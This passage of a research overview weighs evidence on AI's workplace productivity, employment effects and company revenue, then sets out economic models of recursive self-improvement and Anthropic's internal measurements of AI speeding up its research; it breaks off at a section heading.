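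Leaving out one task can greatly change the time saving that an experiment measures. Suppose a programmer submits nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, but leaves out a 20-hour task that AI would finish in two hours. The measured saving would be 5%, but across all ten tasks it would be about 50%, from 38 hours to about 19.

METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, although the problem affected only a minority of programmers and tasks. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), used assumptions chosen to favour AI and estimated a speedup of about 20%.

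The 19% slowdown therefore no longer describes how AI affects programmers' speed. The finding that people can misjudge their own speedup still stands, though it comes from 16 people. METR knows of no other study that has compared workers' beliefs about their speedup with measured times for the same workers and tasks.

Later self-reports need to be read with that in mind. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but only a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work, depending on the question. Both answers can be true, because a researcher who builds a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week has worked much faster, but the dashboard may add little to the project.

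METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

A newer method avoids the problem of people choosing their tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that the newer model was more useful for that task, but the pilot had no group working without AI, so it couldn't measure how much either model helped compared with using no AI.

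### More code than finished software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally check before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

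The company reached that level in the tenth month. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Engineers don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The share of changes that engineers later reversed didn't rise, though reversals would reveal only the more obvious mistakes.

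AI's share of the doubling is less certain. He and his coauthors compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept growing as developers used AI more. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave estimates of 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, but they tend to miss gains that build up slowly.

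Adopting AI raised output by 44% in collections of code created since 2022. In older ones, output rose by only 12%, an increase that could have been due to chance. This may partly explain why programmers gained nothing from AI in METR's 2025 trial, which took place entirely in large, mature projects.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The gains from AI shrank at each step towards a finished product.

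| What they counted | Level after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 2.8 in the table is the 180% rise in coding activity that news reports often quote. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. Developers had published more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release hadn't risen in any of the four.

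These results are compatible with those from He's company. Pull requests roughly doubled there and rose 2.5-fold on GitHub, but He and colleagues didn't measure the steps that follow a pull request. Before a release, someone still has to check the change, decide whether customers want it and prepare the product for launch. If AI speeds up the coding and people do the rest at their old pace, unfinished work piles up.

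Demirer and colleagues estimate how strongly this holds output back. Their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI's output can stand in for human effort at the next step, is 0.25, where 0 means that it can't at all. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1. Then:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%, because human effort hasn't changed. The equal weights are illustrative, but output has a limit under any weights as long as people have to do part of the work.

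The limit goes away if AI also takes over the work that people still do. At He's company, AI had begun to take over checking. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. A drop-in worker would have to go much further and make the decisions too. The same limit applies to AI research as long as people have to choose the experiments.

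Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same obstacle in data from 718 firms. After a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers produced 20–30% more code, but the firm didn't complete significantly more tasks or projects. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. Total employment at the firms didn't fall, and the data were sufficient to detect a decline of more than 2.9%.

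### How widely people use AI

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. In a Gallup survey covering the third quarter of 2026, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. Among programmers, more than 70% use it daily, according to a 2026 figure cited by He and colleagues.

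Many firms that use AI don't report any effect on their profits. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before. A firm can count as a user because a few people in marketing draft emails with a chatbot, so some teams could be making large gains while most make none.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

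The 19% gap is relative to employment in less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs to AI. For example, if employment in both groups had started at 100 and the less exposed jobs had grown to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed jobs at about 89. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks in place of a person.

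The gap is growing. On the same measure, it was about 15% in July 2025 (冷眸, 2026, *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*). The 16% decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in November 2025 isn't part of this trend, because their calculation also adjusted for what was happening at each firm.

AI may not have caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of it began before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. The researchers call their findings early indicators and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

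In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined unemployment in the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. They found no unusual rise among recent graduates compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking didn't change the result. The two studies can both be right, because a graduate who can't become a programmer may find work in an occupation that AI affects less.

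Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was linked to how easily an occupation's work could be done remotely. AI replacing remote workers could explain this link, but so could companies moving remote jobs abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap for young workers in the payroll data after accounting for remote work.

The pattern so far fits a tool that lets experienced staff manage with less junior help. 冷眸 gives the example of a firm that used to hire five graduates and now hires three, because AI does the searching, first drafts and spreadsheets that beginners used to learn from. An AI that could fill only junior posts would at first produce much the same pattern, so the data can't rule out this limited kind of replacement. But they are evidence against AI already being able to replace experienced remote workers in most fields.

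### What customers pay

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because companies rarely keep paying for something useless, whereas surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. By his count, revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow eightfold in early 2026.

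Anthropic drove most of the acceleration. Todd wrote that the company had been growing about tenfold a year, against three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and asked whether it could keep this up once it had overtaken OpenAI. In October 2026 its annualized revenue rose by $10 billion to about $81 billion, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). At that pace, revenue would grow nearly fivefold in a year, which is closer to OpenAI's old rate than to Anthropic's. One month is weak evidence, but the company also warns in its own filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (2026).

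Fivefold growth is still extraordinary for a company of that size, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is useless at work. It is weaker evidence that AI is replacing workers. At $50 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, $81 billion would pay about 810,000 people. If AI workers cost a tenth as much, it would pay for 8 million of them. It would also pay for a tool that helps tens of millions of people and replaces nobody. At He's company, monthly spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and the company still employed its developers.

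### Whether adoption has to take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, however quickly the models improve. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products and adopting those products. Adoption can go only as fast as people and institutions change their habits, rules and organization. Their main historical example is electricity in factories, where owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the factory around it. They also warn that counting users exaggerates adoption, because many people use AI only occasionally.

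The workplace studies mostly support the view that companies adopt AI slowly. The company in He's study was keen on AI and put no limit on what engineers could spend on it, but needed ten months to reach its target. Chen and Stratton describe the steps that come before a firm rolls out AI, such as security checks, legal approval and a small pilot.

People who expect drop-in AI workers reply that this history is about technologies that required workplaces to change, and that these workers wouldn't. Firms already know how to hire, equip, manage and dismiss remote workers. They argue that a business that can take on a remote contractor within two weeks could take on an AI one almost as fast, and that new firms could start with AI staff and undercut existing ones.

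Adoption would still take time, because laws require a licensed person to sign certain documents and insurers would want to know who pays for an AI's mistakes. Computing power would also run short. Todd estimates the world's computing power could do the work of only about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities. These obstacles might delay adoption by months or a few years in most remote jobs, and longer in medicine or law, but they wouldn't delay it by the decades that electricity took.

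Narayanan and Kapoor could make a stronger argument that nobody will soon build an AI that can replace a remote worker, because much of what employees know is unwritten and AI has to learn it inside each organization. But this is a claim about what AI will be able to do. If it is true, the remote-worker forecasts are wrong regardless of how quickly workplaces adopt AI. Otherwise, the history of electricity is a poor guide to how quickly they will adopt it.

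The present data are therefore much stronger evidence about today than about 2028. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a drop-in AI worker for most remote jobs has been on sale for a year. You might also think there would be only a 10% chance of seeing current levels of employment and company output if it had been, and a 90% chance if it hadn't. Your odds that it has been on sale would then fall from 1:4 to 1:36, a probability of less than 3%.

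Suppose you give a 30% chance to an AI that can replace a remote worker arriving in 2028. Today's workplace figures would look almost the same whether or not it was coming, especially if its value comes in a jump, as Aschenbrenner expected. If you think these figures are 85% likely if it is coming and 90% likely if it isn't, seeing them lowers your estimate only from 30% to 29%.

### What the data would look like if one arrived

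If AI were replacing remote workers, hiring would probably change first. Employers would stop advertising for both experienced and beginning remote workers, in fields such as programming, accounting and customer support. Recessions also cut hiring, so comparing remote jobs with similarly paid jobs that people must do in person would help show whether AI was the cause. If hiring for both fell together, AI would be an unlikely cause.

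A drop-in AI worker would differ from a better tool in how quickly it reduced employment. Firms that bought one would employ fewer people in the roles it filled within months, without first spending a year reorganizing, and their output would hold up. Chen and Stratton's method could detect this. They could rule out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9% after firms adopted coding agents, and a drop-in worker should soon cause a larger fall in firms where most people work at a screen. Some firms might instead keep their staff and have more work done because it had become cheaper, but their output should then rise well beyond the 12% limit that Chen and Stratton found.

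AI companies' revenue would grow faster, with much of the new money coming from wage budgets outside software. Competition might hide this by pushing prices down, so Todd suggests also watching chip rental prices. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $2 an hour to rent in spring 2026, and he estimates that one chip can run about ten workers with GPT-5's abilities. If each AI worker could do work worth $50 an hour, employers would bid the rent many times higher. Rents normally fall by about 30% a year as chips improve, but they had risen by 30% in the four months before he wrote. He thought this might be a temporary effect of demand for coding agents. A lasting tenfold rise, together with a fall in remote hiring, would be much harder to explain without a drop-in worker.

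## Mathematical models of recursive self-improvement

AI researchers spend much of their time programming, and AI already makes many programmers faster. This will grow into recursive self-improvement only if faster research produces better AI, and the better AI speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists and forecasters have written this loop as equations, which show what would have to be true for an intelligence explosion to happen but can't show that one is coming.

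### Effective compute, labour uplift and overall acceleration

Aschenbrenner's forecast was based partly on effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Here, "better algorithms" usually means every improvement other than more computation, including better training data.

Nobody can measure algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers usually estimate how much of a gain in capability came from extra computation and attribute the rest to algorithms.

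Labour uplift is how many times faster people would have to work without AI to get as much done as they now do with it. Overall acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier reference period. Suppose computation and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, so effective compute triples twice a year. If AI then makes algorithms improve twice as fast, effective compute triples three times a year. The overall acceleration is only 1.5, because the supply of computation still grows at the same rate.

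Making algorithms improve twice as fast may also take far more than twice the labour, since researchers need computing power for their experiments. For these reasons, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a 1.7-fold overall acceleration due to AI is much more significant than a 1.7-fold labour uplift.

An overall acceleration can also have causes other than AI. The best score on Epoch AI's index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time people developed reasoning models. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration therefore also requires AI to be a plausible cause. The company measures the acceleration against the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

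### When improvement speeds itself up

Most of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. If A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, then:

improvement in A per year = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

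growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how strongly research effort affects growth. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth. λ is probably below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. Epoch AI argues that coordination could matter much more if the number of AI researchers grew extremely fast.

The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, once efficiency has quadrupled, the same effort produces half the growth. Fields from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep growing steadily.

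When people do the research, growth stays constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β. This gives researchers a way to estimate the ratio of the two exponents from past data:

λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the growth equation gives:

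growth rate of A = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

If λ/β is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is below 1, growth slows, and if it is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate.

For example, suppose efficiency first doubles in six months. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each later doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and efficiency grows a thousandfold in just under three years. If the two exponents are equal, a thousandfold gain takes five years. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the same gain takes about ten years. AI does all the research in all three cases, but only the first leads to an explosion, although a thousandfold gain in ten years without any new chips would still be enormous.

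### How fast algorithms have improved

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that λ/β is about 1, almost exactly at the threshold, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year. But estimates of the efficiency gain vary a lot. Most of the estimates in the table come from Cunningham and colleagues' survey of the literature. The sixfold figure comes from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the work behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

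| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | λ/β if research inputs triple every year |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training of small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (initial training at the largest scale) | 0.8 |
| 3 times (initial training, 2024 estimate) | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.1 |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 1.6 |
| 10 times (all stages, 2026 estimate) | 2.1 |

The growth rate of research inputs is also uncertain. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total inputs were quadrupling every year, even the sixfold estimate would give a ratio of only 1.3.

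Companies know more about their own algorithms than outsiders do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated capability growth in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic staff later clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

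Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation have typically been too high. If so, outsiders may have underestimated the gains from better algorithms. Suppose a model's capabilities improved by the amount expected from a 60-fold increase in effective compute. Someone who thought training computation had grown tenfold would attribute a sixfold gain to algorithms. If computation had grown only threefold, the gain from algorithms would be 20-fold.

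Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It can be important even when training runs are small, because companies also use it for experiments to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on the final training of its models.

Better data may explain much of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient over six years, or a little under twice as efficient each year. But Patel and Han's largest training runs used only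 a ten-millionth of Kaplan's 10²⁶ operations, and the companies keep their best methods secret.

If most progress comes from data, AI researchers will have to produce better data as well as better code. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering existing text probably gives only a one-time gain, but that AI could help build the practice tasks companies use in later training.

### Algorithms that work better at large scale

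Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. If researchers measure the benefit of an algorithm discovered years ago in today's much larger models, they overestimate λ/β. Training runs couldn't grow in the same way during an intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this bias is small because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, so training runs have little time to grow between measurements. In his hypothetical example, which covers a whole year, new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient when the company tests them at the new model's scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the old model's scale.

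Even a small bias could change the forecast when λ/β is close to 1. If research inputs had tripled in his example, λ/β would be 1.1 using the first figure and 0.8 using the second, so the correction alone would change the forecast from an explosion to progress that fades. The bias would matter less if the true ratio were near 2.

Algorithms may also work best at large scale because companies have been looking for that kind. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies with ever more chips had little reason to search for algorithms that got more out of a fixed number. AI researchers who were short of chips might search for such algorithms and find them, but past data can't show whether they would.

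### Experiments need computing power

This section has so far treated research effort as a single quantity, but in practice it combines labour, from people or AI, with computing power for experiments. If AI multiplies the labour while computing power stays fixed, the result depends on how well labour can substitute for computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues also used in their study of software releases.

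Let L be labour and K computing power for experiments, both starting at 1 and with equal shares. The Cobb-Douglas formula, which has an elasticity of 1, is:

effort = L^½ × K^½

If labour rises fourfold and computing power stays the same, research goes twice as fast. With an elasticity of one half, the formula is:

effort = 1 / (½ × 1/L + ½ × 1/K)

The same rise in labour now gives an effort of 1 / (0.125 + 0.5), or 1.6. Even with unlimited labour, effort can't exceed 2, because the second term in the brackets stays at one half.

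| Elasticity | 4 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.0 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.87 | 1.9 | 6.8 | About 100 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.98 | 2 |

The four formulas give similar results when labour rises fourfold but very different ones when it rises a hundredfold. Forecasters could therefore agree on how much AI speeds up research now and still disagree widely about what will happen once AI does most of it.

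Fixed computing power also raises the threshold for an explosion. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, research effort grows only with the square root of AI labour, so λ/β has to exceed 2 instead of 1. Only the tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress gives a ratio that high. If the elasticity of substitution between AI labour and computing power is one half, growth eventually fades whatever the ratio is.

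The threshold would go back to 1 if better algorithms reduced the compute needed for useful experiments at the same rate as they reduced the compute needed to run AI researchers. Josephson, writing for Epoch AI, considers it a central question in the debate whether improvements that researchers find on small models also work on large ones. If they do, AI could run huge numbers of small experiments, but if every important idea needs a full-scale test, AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips.

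### Attempts to find the right formula

According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that a value this low would make a software-driven intelligence explosion fizzle out. But manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research. A researcher who is short of chips can design a smaller experiment or think longer about which one to run, while a factory worker without a machine may have nothing to do.

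Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of the formula to data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The method relies on changes in prices. If computing power halves in price relative to salaries and the elasticity is 1, companies will buy twice as much of it per researcher, so its share of their spending won't change. If the elasticity is one half, they will buy only about 1.4 times as much, and its share will fall.

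Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models that companies train. The data also cover only four companies over 11 years, and the companies' spending changed for many reasons besides prices.

History is some evidence against a low elasticity. The computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, far faster than the number of researchers. If the elasticity had been one half throughout, with the same shares, the extra computing power could at most have doubled the pace of research. It seems to have done much more. However, if experiments have to grow with the models, researchers needed most of the extra computing power just to keep up.

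### Testing the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to test the loop while people are still part of it. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If λ/β is 1, the loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

The real gain seems to have been lower. One estimate spreads the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since early 2025, which gives about 9% per point, compounded. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and labour is only part of research effort, so the true gain may have been smaller still.

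But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had no effect and the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight, the recent figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold. In a METR note also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, team members Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) say that the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link in the loop, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

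Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reached the more confident conclusion that if AI automated AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Forethought's is about what could happen after full automation, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' 9% describes a period in which people still directed the work.

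### How three models produce dates

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from 2023, starts with an estimate of the effective compute needed to train AGI, based on comparisons with the human brain. Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, which AI gradually takes over as effective compute grows. Automating these tasks adds to research effort, which raises algorithmic efficiency and, in turn, effective compute.

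The result depends heavily on the size of the gap between partial and full automation. Davidson's best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, closing that gap takes 4.2 years even without speedup from AI. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, it takes 3.2 years. With Davidson's original settings, the model's forecast for AGI was 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the model for faster growth in computing power and algorithms moves the forecast to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

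In the AI Futures Project's model, AI first automates coding, then research taste, and then improves itself without human researchers. The forecast date for automated coding originally depended on extrapolating METR's time horizon, but nobody knows whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Thomas Kwa calculated in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing this one assumption can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

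In August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so the method extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

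If the excess doubles every 3.6 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, the same calculation gives a date of about November 2027. If the uplift in August was really 1.2, it gives about May 2029. This method is less sensitive than the time-horizon one, but it relies on estimates of how much AI speeds people up, which METR's trial showed can be badly wrong.

In the later stages, research taste has to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's settings, taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last in 38% of the simulations. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if nothing else changed. Such a simulation can still reach superintelligence through growth in computing power, but more slowly.

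The choice of equations can change a forecast as much as new data can. When the group replaced the model it had used for *AI 2027*, its median date for full automation of coding moved several years later. The group estimates that expecting less help from early automation added about two years, and including computing power for experiments added about one.

Kwa's model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Kwa's model combines labour and computing power using the Cobb-Douglas formula. People have to do every task that AI can't yet do. The share of tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but never reaches 100%. Kwa's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is 2032.

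Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same date without any feedback. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. With the middle values of his ranges, AI could do about 37% of research tasks at that time, and effective compute has to grow about 17-fold to raise that share from 50% to 73%. If effective compute kept growing at the same rate, AI would be able to do 99% of research tasks in late 2031. The date would be early 2029 if automation were as easy as his range allows. If it were as difficult as his range allows, the date would be mid-2034, or later if growth in computing power slowed.

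Kwa's date therefore depends mainly on how quickly automation increases with effective compute, and also on β. The split between labour and computing power matters little because he expects both to grow quickly. With parameter values in the middle of his ranges, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only about 2.6 times as fast. Much of the progress in his simulations comes from additional chips.

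Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. This conclusion is too strong, because most of the models share the same equation and many of the same guesses. He also noted that testing his model on data from before 2026 probably wasn't feasible, since AI had automated so little research until 2025. The AI Futures Project's model did badly on an early test in November 2026, because it had implied that the acceleration at Anthropic was very unlikely.

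Lifland and colleagues also cite a smaller model by Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives within about a year if a software-only explosion happens. The model is useful for estimating how fast an explosion would be, but it can't be evidence that one will happen, because it assumes one.

### Faster research without better office workers

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate even if broad ones don't, especially if computers can easily check research results but other work depends on data that AI companies don't have.

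AI may be able to improve only some parts of AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same. If AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper and can't improve the other, the total cost falls by only about half. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until someone improved the second process. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot that helps pick apples but has so far reached only the low-hanging ones.

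These models are therefore weak evidence for the remote-worker claim. The AI Futures Project says its model's step from skill at AI research to skill at everything else is very rough.

### The measurement that would decide between them

The models' predictions differ most on how fast algorithms would improve if AI labour grew enormously and computing power for experiments did not. An AI company could test this by giving all its research teams the same computing power for experiments and giving half of them, chosen at random, a hundred times as much AI labour as the rest. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal shares, the teams with more labour would make about ten times as much progress as the others. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, they would make about twice as much. A test with only four times the labour would cost less, but the predicted results would be 2 times and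 1.6 times as much progress, which would be hard to tell apart.

The company should measure progress as the gain in efficiency at a fixed scale of training, as Davidson recommends, so that growing training runs don't inflate the result. It would also have to repeat the trial about every six months, because a single trial can show how much extra labour helps but not how quickly ideas are getting harder to find.

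Cunningham and colleagues propose a similar randomised experiment, but expect it to be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would provide some information, but would have the same weakness as programmers' guesses about their own speed.

Companies have started to publish relevant data, but not yet enough to answer the question. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released curves of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But loss leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, and nobody can calculate efficiency from it without knowing how much computation went into each model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI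 does, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. If Anthropic also published its yearly efficiency gains at a fixed scale and the growth of each research input, outsiders could estimate λ/β much more accurately.

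## Measurements of AI speeding up research inside AI companies

A model of recursive self-improvement is hard to test without knowing how much AI already speeds up AI research, and AI companies hold most of the data. Most of the public figures come from Anthropic, which also let METR study its internal records in 2026. These figures range from counts of code, which are easy to collect but hard to interpret, to METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

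### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the average code contributor at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2021 to 2024. The figure had been 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic warned that eight times was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines doesn't measure their quality.

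In a July METR note that some of his colleagues disagree with, Thomas Kwa estimated what the figure might imply for research. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Under these assumptions, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives a labour uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

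The estimated uplift depends little on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as deciding which experiment to run, because researchers choose how to spend their time. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers will move to other work and spend only 17% of their time coding, so they must be coding 23 times as fast to merge eight times as much code. Their uplift is then 2.75. If extra code is a good substitute, they will spend 83% of their time coding, need to be only 4.8 times as fast, and have an uplift of 2.9.

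Other assumptions matter more. If AI helps less with the most important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that estimate is very uncertain. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.8 gives a 4.4-fold rise and an uplift of about 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains more of the rise than that, because output per person more than tripled after the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code.

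Researchers may also be producing code they would never have bothered to write by hand. At METR, for example, someone made a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa's method overestimates the value of such code if people write it because it's fun. But if AI makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5.

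His method does badly on the GitHub developers whom Demirer and colleagues studied. These developers produced 17 times as many lines of code, which would imply an uplift of about 4, but released only 1.3 times as much software. Releases are a crude measure of value, and Anthropic's researchers may choose their work more carefully. Even so, a method that can overshoot by that much only weakly supports the figure of 2.5.

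Anthropic has also published tests of its models' research skills. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. When Anthropic asked its models to speed up training code, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These results show that AI can do some valuable research tasks very well, but they don't measure how much of a researcher's week those tasks take up.

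### How much faster the staff feel

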